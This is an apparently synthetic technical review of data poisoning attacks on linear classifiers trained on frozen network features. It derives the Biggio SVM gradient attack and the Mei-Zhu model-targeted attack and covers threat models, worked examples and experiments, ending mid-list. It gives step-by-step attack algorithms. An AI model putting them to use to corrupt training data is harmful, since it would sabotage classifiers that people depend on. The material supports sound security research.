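# Data poisoning of linear classifiers trained on frozen deep features

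## Training a linear classifier on a frozen network, and who can poison it

In a data poisoning attack, someone changes or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the model's code or the computer that runs it, only a way to get examples into the training set, which can be easy. For example, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that malware detectors often learn from samples that web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines) collect, so anyone who writes malware can contribute.

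These classifiers combine a large neural network, which someone else trained and the user leaves unchanged, with a small linear classifier that the user trains on the network's outputs. Researchers first studied poisoning on simpler models. Biggio and his co-authors attacked the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by as wide a gap as it can. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, stated the problem in a general form. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a closely related calculation to attack a classifier built on a frozen network. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, replaced most of the calculation with a shortcut called feature collision.

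### From an image to a prediction

Suppose a practitioner wants to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, an example from Koh and Liang and from Shafahi's group. The practitioner downloads Inception v3, an image classifier already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and removes its last layer. The remaining network is the feature extractor, $f$, which maps an image $x$ to a vector $f(x)$ of 2,048 numbers, called the image's deep features. The individual numbers may not mean anything to a person, but images of similar things tend to have vectors that are close together.

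The practitioner runs every training image through $f$ once and stores the results. From then on the training problem is a table with one row per image, 2,048 columns of features and a column of labels, say $y=+1$ for dog and $y=-1$ for fish. A linear head fitted to this table consists of 2,048 weights $w$ and one offset $b$. It gives each image the score

$$s = w \cdot f(x) + b,$$

and predicts "dog" if the score is positive and "fish" if it is negative. The points with a score of exactly zero form a flat decision boundary in feature space.

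Two recipes for choosing $w$ and $b$ recur throughout the poisoning literature. Regularised logistic regression minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

and the linear SVM minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; 1-y_i s_i\right).$$

Mei and Zhu write both formulas in this form, but with the raw input in place of $f(x_i)$. The product $y_i s_i$ is positive when the head classifies example $i$ correctly, and it grows as the example moves further from the boundary on the correct side. The first formula uses the logistic loss for each example, and the second uses the hinge loss. The $\lVert w\rVert^2$ term is the regulariser, which keeps the weights small, more strongly as $\mu$ rises or as $C$ falls.

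An example with $y_i s_i = 2$ has a logistic loss of about 0.13 and a hinge loss of zero. At $y_i s_i = -3$, a bad mistake, the losses are about 3.05 and 4. Under both losses, an example far on the wrong side of the boundary therefore strongly influences where the boundary is placed, which an attacker can exploit. An example that the head already classifies correctly by a wide margin still has a little influence on the weights under the logistic loss, whereas a small change to an example with zero hinge loss leaves an SVM's weights unchanged.

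In frozen-feature training, the extractor's weights stay fixed and training updates only the linear head. Koh and Liang note that retraining just the top layer of Inception v3 is equivalent to logistic regression on the features beneath it. The alternative is end-to-end training, which can change every layer's weights, whether they start from random values or from a pre-trained network.

The literature has several names for training a linear classifier on a frozen network. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, uses "linear probing" and "head-only training". *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which develops a later clean-label attack, uses "linear transfer learning". *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 poisoning papers, uses "fine-tuning", which is unfortunate because most people use that term for further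 training of the whole network.

### Why people build classifiers this way

People usually train a linear classifier on a frozen network because they have few labels. Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*, give a recent example from marine science, where labelling takes taxonomic expertise and even specialists find some images hard. They used an 86-million-parameter version of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network that had no underwater training, to turn each image into 768 numbers, and fitted logistic regression to those. The benchmark has 20 categories and 6,559 training images.

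With 13 labelled images per category, about 4% of the training set, the classifier reached a macro F1 score of 81.8% (an average over categories that penalises both missed and false detections). With all the labels it reached 91.5%, compared with 88.9% for the best published network trained end to end on the same benchmark. The improvement is uncertain, because the confidence interval around 91.5% starts at 89.0% and the older figure has no measure of variation between runs. Still, the method is attractive because it at least roughly matches the specialised network, runs on commodity hardware and needs no neural-network training.

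Training a linear classifier on frozen features does not suit every task. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of networks trained on DNA sequences, found that frozen features work well when the answer depends on the overall composition of a sequence, but are less reliable when it depends on a local, position-sensitive detail such as a splice site. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports a comparable loss in medical images. It uses an ordinary pipeline of regularised logistic regression on frozen features, and one of its extractors outputs a 2,048-number vector, the same size as Inception v3's.

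The method's advantages also create opportunities for attackers. With 13 images in each of 20 categories, the training set has 260 examples, so a single planted image would be about 0.4% of the data. The extractor is also often a public file. Rost's team, for example, name the exact version of DINOv3 they used so that others can repeat the work.

### Goal, power, knowledge and visibility

Attackers can poison training data in very different situations, and results from one may not apply to another. Four properties of the attacker distinguish most of these situations.

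A poisoning attack may be indiscriminate or targeted. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants more errors on test data in general. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the prediction on one or a few chosen test inputs, called targets, without altering the inputs themselves. The attacker would prefer the classifier to work normally on everything else so that nobody investigates. Shafahi's group give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. A filter that blocked all email would be useless to the retailer and would expose the attack.

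Cinà and colleagues noted in their survey that researchers had proposed indiscriminate attacks only for models trained from scratch, although these attacks were not in principle limited to that setting. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) has since studied them for linear heads on fixed extractors, so work on the frozen-feature case now covers both indiscriminate and targeted attacks.

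An attacker's power is the ability to add new examples, alter the inputs of existing ones, change their labels, or do some combination of these. It also includes the poisoning budget, which is the number or share of examples the attacker can poison. Adding examples is usually the most plausible, since outsiders can seldom edit a database but can often contribute to it. Budgets in the literature range from one example to the entire training set. According to Cinà's survey, the upper end is doubtful because an attacker could rarely control that much data when it comes from many people.

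Attackers also differ in whether they know the extractor, the rest of the training data, and the learning algorithm, including settings such as $\mu$ or $C$. A targeted attacker must also know the target in advance. Biggio's group assume that the attacker knows the training data. They concede that this is generally unrealistic, but argue that it gives a worst case and that a real attacker could collect a substitute data set from the same source. It is more realistic to assume that the attacker knows the extractor, because many practitioners start from the same few public networks.

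Attacks differ in what a person checking the data would notice. In a clean-label attack, a human would judge every poisoned example to be correctly labelled. The attacker needs no control over labelling and can, as Shafahi and colleagues suggest, leave images on the web for a data-collecting program to pick up.

What an attacker can change is separate from whether a person would notice the change, but *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats "input modification" and "clean-label" as two names for one type of attack. An attacker who leaves the label alone but alters a picture of a dog until nobody could recognise it has modified only the input, yet the attack is not clean-label. An attack can also be clean-label without modifying an existing input, as when the attacker adds an entirely new image and an honest annotator labels it.

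### Two attacks that look similar

Poisoning takes place before or during training, whereas an adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at test time to fool a model whose training data may be sound. The attacker must control the input when the model is used, and the retailer cannot edit the competitor's email.

Backdoor attacks fall between the two. The attacker plants training examples that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or a pair of sunglasses on a face, and the trained model then misclassifies inputs that carry the same trigger. The attacker must therefore modify both the training data and the test input. The targeted attacks discussed here leave the test input unchanged, so *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark study, calls them "triggerless". Confusingly, Shafahi's group write that their target gains a "backdoor" into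 the wrong class, but they mean only that the decision boundary has moved around the target.

### Which of the early papers used deep features

Later work tends to cite the four early papers together. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) lists all four and says that they "target linear classifiers over deep features", which is wrong for two of them.

Biggio and colleagues trained their SVM directly on the 784 pixel values of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without using a neural network. Mei and Zhu used tabular data: 1,600 wines with 11 measurements each, 4,601 emails described by 57 word and character frequencies, and a century of records of how many days a year Lake Mendota in Wisconsin stayed frozen. The lake task was to fit a trend line, not train a classifier. Of the three earlier papers, only Koh and Liang's used deep features,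 and Shafahi's group then reused the same network and dog-and-fish task.

Koh and Liang's experiment has also been misdescribed. Cinà's survey says they trained an SVM with a radial basis function kernel (which gives a curved rather than a flat boundary) on a network's features. Their paper does include such an SVM, but it took raw pixels as input and served as a comparison in a separate experiment on how models reach their predictions. The model they attacked was Inception v3 with a retrained top layer.

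These slips affect how to interpret the evidence, because an attack on a classifier trained on 100 images of 784 pixels each doesn't show how easily someone could poison a head trained on 2,048 deep features. The table below therefore lists each classifier's input alongside the four properties of the attacker.

| Work | Input to the classifier | Goal | Power | Knowledge | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
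| Biggio and colleagues | Raw pixels | Indiscriminate | Add points with a wrong label | Training data and algorithm | Not clean-label |
| Mei and Zhu (the two classification attacks) | Tabular measurements | Weights of the attacker's choosing | Alter the features of any or all points; labels fixed | Training data and algorithm | Labels unchanged, large changes penalised; no human check |
| Koh and Liang | Deep features | Targeted | Alter existing images; labels fixed | Extractor, training data and algorithm | Clean-label |
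| Shafahi and colleagues | Deep features | Targeted | Add images that others label | Extractor, but not the training data | Clean-label |

Mei and Zhu's attack fits the scheme badly because the attacker picks a set of weights and tries to make the learner arrive at them, and those weights could serve either a general or a narrow purpose. Cinà's survey classifies the attack as clean-label because it leaves the labels unchanged, but no one tested whether a person would accept an altered row of wine measurements.

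The older methods remain relevant because the linear head is itself a linear classifier, trained with the same losses. Whatever Biggio's group and Mei and Zhu worked out about how the weights respond when a training vector moves still holds when that vector is $f(x)$ instead of $x$. What the frozen network adds is one more step for the attacker, who can submit an image but cannot submit a feature vector. Suppose $g$ is the direction in feature space that would help the attacker most. The corresponding direction in pixels is

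$$J_f(x)^{\top} g,$$

where $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the 2,048 features with respect to the pixels. For a classifier on raw pixels that matrix is simply the identity. For Inception v3 the attacker has to differentiate through the entire network, even though the victim trains only its last layer.

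## The first gradient attack on a support vector machine

When a classifier works directly on pixels, the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through a network and only needs to find which direction to move a training example. Biggio and colleagues showed how to do this for the SVM in 2012. They wrote that earlier studies of poisoning had dealt only with simple anomaly detectors. Ten years later, the International Conference on Machine Learning gave their paper its Test of Time award. AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) reports that the committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on the subject.

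The attacker adds a single example $(x_c, y_c)$ to the training set, choosing the label $y_c$ at the start and then changing only the input $x_c$. Biggio's group call the class given by $y_c$ the attacking class and the other the attacked class. If the attacker adds a picture of a 7 with the label "1", the 1s are the attacking class and the 7s are the attacked class.

To measure the damage, the attacker sets aside a validation set of $m$ correctly labelled examples and adds up the hinge loss on them:

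$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\; 1-y_k s_k\right).$$

Here $s_k$ is the score that the SVM gives to validation example $k$ after training on the poisoned data. The attacker looks for the $x_c$ that maximizes $L$. The number of misclassified examples would be a more direct measure, but it changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

This is a bilevel (two-level) problem because the attacker has to train an SVM to evaluate each choice of $x_c$. For a digit image of 784 pixels, nudging each pixel in turn and retraining would take 784 training runs for each step. Biggio's group found a way to compute the effect of all those nudges from a single trained SVM. Mei and Zhu later generalized the method to other learners.

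### Three groups of training points

The calculation relies on a second description of the SVM, which mathematicians call the dual. It assigns each training example a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$, and builds the weights out of the training examples themselves:

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0.$$

The size of $\alpha_i$ therefore determines how much example $i$ contributes to the boundary. Once training has finished, every example belongs to one of three groups:

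- **Reserve points** have $\alpha_i = 0$. They lie on the correct side, beyond the margin ($y_i s_i > 1$), and deleting one would leave the classifier unchanged.
- **Margin support vectors** have $0 < \alpha_i < C$ and lie exactly on the margin ($y_i s_i = 1$).
- **Error support vectors** have $\alpha_i = C$ and lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary ($y_i s_i < 1$). Despite the name, the SVM may classify them correctly.

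A poison that ends up as a reserve point has no effect on the classifier. A mislabelled example deep inside the attacked class normally becomes an error support vector and adds $C y_c x_c$ to the weights, the most any example at that position can add.

The cap also suggests that an SVM with a large $C$ (weak regularisation) should be easier to poison. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* on the digits 8 and 9, using 500 training images and ten random splits of the data. A linear SVM with $C=100$ was more vulnerable than one with $C=0.01$.

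### How the solution responds to a small move

Suppose the attack point is an error support vector and the attacker slightly changes one of its coordinates, $x_{c,u}$. The reserve points keep $\alpha_i=0$ and the error support vectors keep $\alpha_i=C$. Only the offset $b$ and the $\alpha$ values of the margin support vectors can change, and they must change so that every margin support vector stays on the margin.

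Write $S$ for the set of margin support vectors, and a prime for the rate of change with respect to $x_{c,u}$. Differentiating the condition $s_i = y_i$ for each $i$ in $S$, together with the condition that the $\alpha_i y_i$ sum to zero, gives

$$\sum_{j\in S} y_j (x_j\cdot x_i)\,\alpha_j' + b' = -\alpha_c y_c\, x_{i,u} \quad \text{for each } i \in S,$$

$$\sum_{j\in S} y_j \alpha_j' = 0.$$

With 20 margin support vectors, for example, these are 21 linear equations in 21 unknowns. The coefficients on the left are the same whichever pixel the attacker changes, so the attacker can solve the equations for all 784 pixels by inverting a single 21-by-21 matrix.

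The change in the validation loss follows from the chain rule. Only validation examples with a positive hinge loss count:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{c,u}} = -\sum_{k:\,y_k s_k<1} y_k\left[\alpha_c y_c\, x_{k,u} + \sum_{j\in S} y_j (x_j\cdot x_k)\,\alpha_j' + b'\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of moving the attack point, and the other two are the effects of the margin support vectors and the offset readjusting. All three are proportional to $\alpha_c$, so if the attack point becomes a reserve point, the gradient vanishes and the attacker has no direction to follow.

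The final formula in the original paper by Biggio and colleagues omits the minus sign that its definition of $L$ requires. The conference version also drops a factor when inverting the matrix, but a later version restores the factor. Demontis and colleagues give a compact form with consistent signs.

### A worked example with four points

A two-dimensional example illustrates the equations. It uses $C=1$ and three honest training points: $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$ with label $+1$, and $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$. The attacker adds a point at $(0.5, q)$ with label $-1$ and chooses the height $q$.

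At $q=0$ the trained SVM has $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$, so the boundary is vertical. The points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ are margin support vectors, while $(0,0)$ and the attack point are error support vectors.

Moving the attack point slightly to the right has no effect, because the $\alpha$ values of the two margin support vectors each rise by half the distance moved and together cancel the change exactly. Moving it upwards tilts the boundary. Neither margin support vector has a vertical component to offset the move, so the second weight becomes $-q$.

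Cauwenberghs and Poggio give the general geometric rule behind this in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*. How much an example affects its own classification depends on its distance from the space that the margin support vectors span, adjusted for the constraint that the $\alpha_i y_i$ sum to zero.

The table follows the attack point upwards and records the hinge loss on one validation example, at $(1, 1.5)$ with label $+1$.

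| Height $q$ | $\alpha_c$ | Second weight | Loss on the validation example | Group of the attack point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Error support vector |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.50 | Error support vector |
| 1.22 | 1 | −1.22 | 1.84 | Changing group |
| 2 | 0.38 | −0.75 | 1.13 | Margin support vector |
| 4 | 0.09 | −0.38 | 0.56 | Margin support vector |

At $q=1$ the SVM already misclassifies the validation example, and the gradient of the loss is 1.5 per unit of height. Extrapolating this gradient to $q=2$ gives a loss of 3.0, but the true loss there is 1.13, lower than at $q=1$. At about $q=1.22$ the boundary has tilted enough for the attack point to reach the margin, and from then on a smaller $\alpha_c$ is enough to keep it there.

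The gradient holds only while every example stays in its current group, because a different set of equations applies as soon as one moves to another of the three groups.

Poisoning can greatly change which training examples are support vectors. *Truth Serum* (2022), a study of how poisoning makes models leak their training data, used flipped labels to turn more clean examples into support vectors. Averaged over five trials, the number of support vectors in a linear SVM rose from 121 to 512.

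### The algorithm

The attack repeats the gradient calculation many times:

1. The attacker trains an SVM on the clean training data.
2. The attacker copies an arbitrary example of the attacked class and flips its label. This copy is the starting point for $x_c$.
3. The attacker updates the SVM so that it is optimal for the training data plus the current attack point.
4. The attacker computes the gradient of $L$ on the validation set, scales it to length one, and moves $x_c$ a small fixed distance in that direction.
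5. If $x_c$ has left the permitted range, the attacker moves it back to the edge.
6. The attacker returns to step 3, and stops when a step changes the loss by less than a chosen threshold.

Flipping the label of a typical example puts the attack point well on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where its $\alpha_c$ is large. Biggio and colleagues warn against starting too close to the attacking class, because the point may become a reserve point and stop moving.

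Step 3 uses Cauwenberghs and Poggio's method of adding an example to an SVM without retraining from scratch. The new example starts with $\alpha_c=0$. If it already lies beyond the margin on the correct side, the method stops. Otherwise it raises $\alpha_c$ and adjusts the coefficients of the margin support vectors to keep every condition satisfied, until some example is about to change group. It then updates the groups and continues, reaching the exact SVM solution after a finite number of these stages. Retraining exactly after each attack step ensures that the next gradient is computed from the correct groups, even if the last step changed them.

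The small fixed step makes the attack slow, and the digit attacks by Biggio and his colleagues ran for up to about 400 iterations. They kept the step fixed because it is hard to calculate how far $x_c$ can move before an example changes group, and they judged that searching over step lengths would take too much computation. Demontis and colleagues later did search for a good step length, and typically needed about a hundred iterations. Neither version is guaranteed to find the best attack point, because $L$ can have several local peaks and gradient ascent climbs whichever one is near its starting point.

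Step 5 is essential for a linear SVM. An error support vector contributes $C y_c x_c$, which grows as the point moves outwards, so the loss may still be rising when the point is far from any real data. Biggio's group call the error surface unbounded for this reason, which is a little strong, since the four-point example has a peak and the regulariser always keeps the weights finite. But an attacker cannot count on finding a peak at a plausible position, and real inputs have limits anyway, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) made these limits an explicit part of the problem in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, with a lower and an upper bound for every feature.

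### Curved boundaries and real inputs

An SVM can also learn a curved boundary by replacing each dot product $x_i\cdot x_j$ with a kernel $K(x_i,x_j)$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The SVM then implicitly draws a flat boundary in another feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. According to Biggio's group, earlier attacks on such models could construct a poison only in that other space. This was a serious limitation because the computed point may not correspond to any actual email or image.

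Their gradient avoids the difficulty because it depends on the attack point only through derivatives of the kernel, which the attacker can take with respect to the original input. For the linear kernel, the derivative of $K(x_i,x_c)$ is $x_i$. For the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $K = e^{-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x_i-x_c\rVert^2}$, the derivative is $\gamma K(x_i,x_c)(x_i-x_c)$, which approaches zero as the two points move far apart. A remote point therefore has almost no influence on an RBF SVM's score near the real data, so the attacker has less reason to move it far away.

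The same scheme applies to a linear SVM on frozen deep features, with $K(x_i,x_c)=f(x_i)\cdot f(x_c)$, as long as the attacker can differentiate the feature extractor $f$. Biggio's group assumed a simple correspondence between the raw data and the features, as with digit images. They left open harder cases, such as spam filters whose features come from non-smooth processing of the text.

### Experiments on Gaussian clouds and digits

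The first test used two round clusters of points in the plane, centred at $(-1.5,0)$ and $(1.5,0)$ with variance 0.6 in each direction. Each class had 25 training points and 500 validation points. Because the points had only two coordinates, Biggio's group could place an attack point at every position on a grid, retrain the SVM each time and map the error, then check where the gradient led.

For the linear SVM, the attack point moved to a corner of the permitted square, which ran from −4 to 4 in each direction. For the RBF SVM, it stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, where classification error was also the highest in the mapped area. The damage was small. The error scales in the plots reach about 6% for the linear SVM and 3.5% for the RBF SVM, while even the best possible classifier would misclassify about 2.6% of points. The experiment mainly shows that following the gradient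 increases the hinge loss and that hinge loss is a reasonable substitute for classification error.

The second test used MNIST digits in three pairs: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each run trained a linear SVM with $C=1$ on 100 images, used 500 more for validation, and tested on MNIST's own test images of the two digits. In the runs that the paper illustrates, one attack point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The error was much lower at the first iteration, when the point's label had been flipped but the point had not yet been moved, so moving it caused most of the increase.

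The 2012 paper calls these "exemplary runs". According to the 2014 chapter, the researchers ran each attack from five starting points and kept the best result. In a separate experiment, they added several points one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over random training sets. Here the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. Results varied widely between runs, which the researchers attributed to the small training and validation sets. The average is a better guide to what an attacker could expect, and it still shows a large effect from about five images.

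It is less clear how much of the damage depends on the gradient. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) repeated the attack on two of the digit pairs, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0, with 400 training images and five runs, and compared it with a heuristic that needs much less computation. The heuristic blends several images of the attacked class, adjusts the blend until it lies where examples of that class are densest, and gives it the other label. It needs neither the victim's training data nor any retraining. It did about as much damage as the gradient attack, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. When the attacker can add many mislabelled points, placing them sensibly may work nearly as well as optimising their positions.

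The size of the effect also depends on the data. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) compared several attacks on linear SVMs with poisons equal to 3% of the training set. On the digit pairs 1 against 7 and 6 against 9, the best attack raised the error by less than 4 percentage points. On the Enron spam emails and on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, the error rose by much more than 3 points. So the 1s and 7s that Biggio's group used are fairly resistant, and the group's tiny training set probably explains a good part of its result.

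The tiny training set in the digit experiments is less of an objection when the results are applied to linear heads. The underwater classifier described earlier was trained on only 260 examples of 768 features each, which is not far from the digit experiments' 100 examples of 784 pixels. But deep features are distributed very differently from pixels, so the comparison can't replace a direct test.

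### What the attacker has to know and control

Biggio's group gave the attacker the complete training set, and in 2014 they still left the more realistic case, an attacker without it, to future work. Demontis's group tested that case by computing poisons against a substitute classifier and then using them on the victim. The poisons generally worked best when the two classifiers were about equally strongly regularised. In some cases they did more harm than poisons computed against the victim itself, perhaps because gradient ascent on a smoother substitute reached a better maximum. Full knowledge of the training data therefore seems helpful for this attack but not necessary.

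Controlling the label is much harder. A spammer can send any message, but the recipients decide whether to mark it as spam. Biggio's group call this an important practical limitation of their method. The attack starts with a deliberately mislabeled image, and anyone who checked that image would see a 7 marked as a 1.

The optimisation also changes how the digits look. The lower part of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1, the bottom of the 9 becomes rounder, like an 8, and a ring of noise appears around the 4, so that it looks more like a 0. This resemblance to the false label might make the label easier to accept, but the images also become visibly blurred. Nobody asked human annotators to label the finished images.

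Demontis's group found that poisoning a weakly regularised SVM took only minimal changes to the starting digit, while poisoning a strongly regularised one took large, obvious changes. Even with minimal changes, this is not a clean-label attack, because the digit had the wrong label before the attacker altered its pixels.

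## Steering a classifier towards chosen weights

Biggio and his co-authors had their attacker maximise a loss, without choosing the SVM's weights in advance. Mei and Zhu let the attacker choose the weights first and then look for a small change to the training data that makes the learner produce them. Their method can serve many purposes, because the attacker can choose weights that raise the error on all test data, ignore one word in an email or misclassify a single image.

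An attack that steers a classifier towards chosen weights is called a model-targeted attack. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) credit Mei and Zhu with the first one. The attacker first chooses harmful weights, then finds data that produce them. The second step is much harder when the data must be ordinary-looking images.

### Risk, effort and a two-level problem

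Let $D_0$ be the original training data, $D$ the poisoned data, and $\hat\theta(D)$ the parameters that the learner finds from $D$. For a linear head, these are the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{D}\; R_A\big(\hat\theta(D)\big) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(D) \text{ minimises } O_L(D,\theta).$$

The learner's objective $O_L$ could be, for example, the regularised logistic loss. The attacker risk $R_A$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker has chosen weights $w^*$, a natural measure is $\frac12\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$. The attacker effort $E_A$ measures how much the data have changed, for example $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert X-X_0\rVert^2$, where $X$ holds the features of all the training examples. A larger $\lambda$ penalises changes more heavily, so the attacker accepts weights further from $w^*$. The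 attacker can also face hard limits, such as changing at most $B$ examples.

The problem has two levels, as in the attack by Biggio's group. Two-level problems are NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method solves all of them.

Mei and Zhu adapted this formulation from machine teaching, which studies how a teacher should choose examples for a learner. Suppose a learner puts its boundary midway between the nearest examples of two classes. A teacher can convey a cut-off of 0.5 with two examples, 0.4 labelled "small" and 0.6 labelled "large", whereas randomly chosen examples would usually give a less exact answer. In the poisoning problem, the teacher is an attacker and the lesson is a training set. *Machine Teaching*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison web page on Zhu's research, lists poisoning as the theory's security application, alongside uses in education.

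### The implicit gradient

Mei and Zhu's next step is to replace the learner's problem with equations that hold at its solution. For a problem with constraints, these are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Logistic regression has no constraints, so the conditions reduce to a gradient of zero:

$$F(\theta, D) = \nabla_\theta O_L(D,\theta) = 0.$$

If the learner's objective is convex, any parameters $\theta$ that satisfy $F(\theta,D)=0$ solve the training problem. The attacker can therefore replace the two-level problem with a single-level one, minimising $R_A + E_A$ over $D$ and $\theta$ together, subject to this equation.

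There is usually no formula for $\theta$ in terms of the data, but the equation is enough to find its derivative. Suppose the attacker changes one number $x$ in the training data by a small amount $dx$. After retraining, the parameters will have changed by some $d\theta$, and $F$ must still be zero, so

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}\,d\theta + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,dx = 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dx} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

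Here $H=\partial F/\partial\theta$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. The result is called the implicit gradient because the equation defines $\theta$ only implicitly.

The implicit function theorem justifies this calculation if $F$ is continuously differentiable and $H$ is invertible. For regularised logistic regression, $H$ is always invertible because the $\mu$ in the regulariser makes it positive definite. Mei and Zhu also require a convex learner that satisfies certain regularity conditions, and data that the attacker can change continuously. The method therefore covers changes to pixel values or word frequencies, but not switching a label from "dog" to "fish".

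The attacker can find the gradient for every training example by solving a single set of linear equations, $Hv = w-w^*$. Leaving out the offset, the gradient of the risk with respect to the features $x_i$ of example $i$ is

$$p_i\,y_i\,v \;-\; p_i(1-p_i)\,(x_i\cdot v)\,w,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the wrong label. Both terms contain $p_i$, so small changes to an example have little effect if the model already classifies it with confidence. For a head on 2,048 features plus an offset, $H$ has about 4.2 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. For a network with 20 million trainable weights it would have 400 trillion.

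After each gradient step, the attacker moves the data back into the permitted range and retrains the model. (Mei and Zhu's printed update adds the gradient of the attacker's objective, but minimising that objective requires subtracting it.)

Their formula for the SVM treats each coefficient $\alpha_i$ as a constant, so moving $x_i$ by a small amount changes $w$ by $\alpha_i y_i$ times that amount. This is only the direct effect in the gradient that Biggio's group derived, and it omits the readjustment of the margin support vectors. In the earlier four-point example, moving the attack point to the right has no effect on the SVM, yet the formula gives a change of −1 in the first weight for each unit moved. Retraining after every step corrects the weights, but the next step may still go in a poor direction.

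### A check by hand

The simplest test of the implicit gradient is a straight line through the origin, fitted by least squares. The training points are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, so the best slope is $\theta=1$. The condition for the best slope is

$$F = \sum_i x_i(\theta x_i - y_i) = 0.$$

To find the effect of moving the second input, $x_2$, the attacker needs two derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta} = x_1^2+x_2^2 = 5, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = 2\theta x_2 - y_2 = 2.$$

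The slope should therefore change by $-2/5=-0.4$ per unit increase in $x_2$. The predicted slope after moving $x_2$ from 2 to 2.1 is 0.960, and refitting the line gives $5.2/5.41 = 0.961$.

The estimate is less accurate for large moves. At $x_2=3$ it gives 0.6, while the true slope is 0.7. An attacker who wants a slope of 0.9 would first move $x_2$ to 2.25, where refitting gives a slope of 0.907. Recalculating the derivative at that point and moving $x_2$ to about 2.271 gives 0.900.

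### Wine, spam and lake ice

Mei and Zhu tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the attacker wanted a wine-rating SVM to rely almost entirely on alcohol content. Mei and Zhu chose $w^*$ by relabelling the wines according to alcohol alone and training a separate SVM on the new labels. The attack reached an attacker risk of about zero on the real labels with an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point where $w^*$ gives it zero hinge loss, needed an effort of 515.

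In the second task, the attacker wanted a logistic regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". Mei and Zhu chose the target weights $w^*$ by setting the frequency of that word to zero in every email and training on the result. Using those altered emails as the poisoned data would reach the target exactly, with an effort of 390. The optimised attack, with an effort of only 232, lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate email until the word no longer helped to tell them apart.

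Optimising the attack reduced the effort by 28% in the wine task and about 40% in the spam task. But both comparisons are with very simple methods, and the attacker could alter every row of the data, so the experiments are better evidence that the calculation works than that the attack is a realistic threat.

In the lake-ice task, the attacker wanted to hide a warming trend. A line fitted to the yearly records from 1900 to 2000 has a slope of about −0.1 frozen days per year, and the attacker could change the recorded number of days to make the line flat. Mei and Zhu solved this problem twice, using a different measure of the attacker's effort each time.

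If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole series. With the rounded slope of −0.1, it removes about 5 days from the 1900 record, adds about 5 to the 2000 record, and changes the others in proportion to their distance from 1950. This takes an effort of about 860, compared with 29,500 for changing only the 2000 record. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack changes only the 2000 record, by roughly 170 days. The effort is then also about 170, compared with 255 for tilting the whole series.

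An analyst would notice 170 extra days of ice much more easily than a gradual tilt. The effort measure is supposed to represent the attacker's wish to avoid detection, so a poorly chosen one can give a conspicuous attack a low effort score.

### How many poisons the chosen weights need

Mei and Zhu's attacker edits existing examples. An attacker who can only add examples also needs to know how many will be enough, and Suya's group designed an attack that helps to answer this. It builds the set of poisons one at a time:

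1. The attacker trains the model on the clean data and the poisons chosen so far.
2. The attacker finds the input and label for which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. The attacker adds that example and returns to step 1, stopping when the largest excess is small enough.

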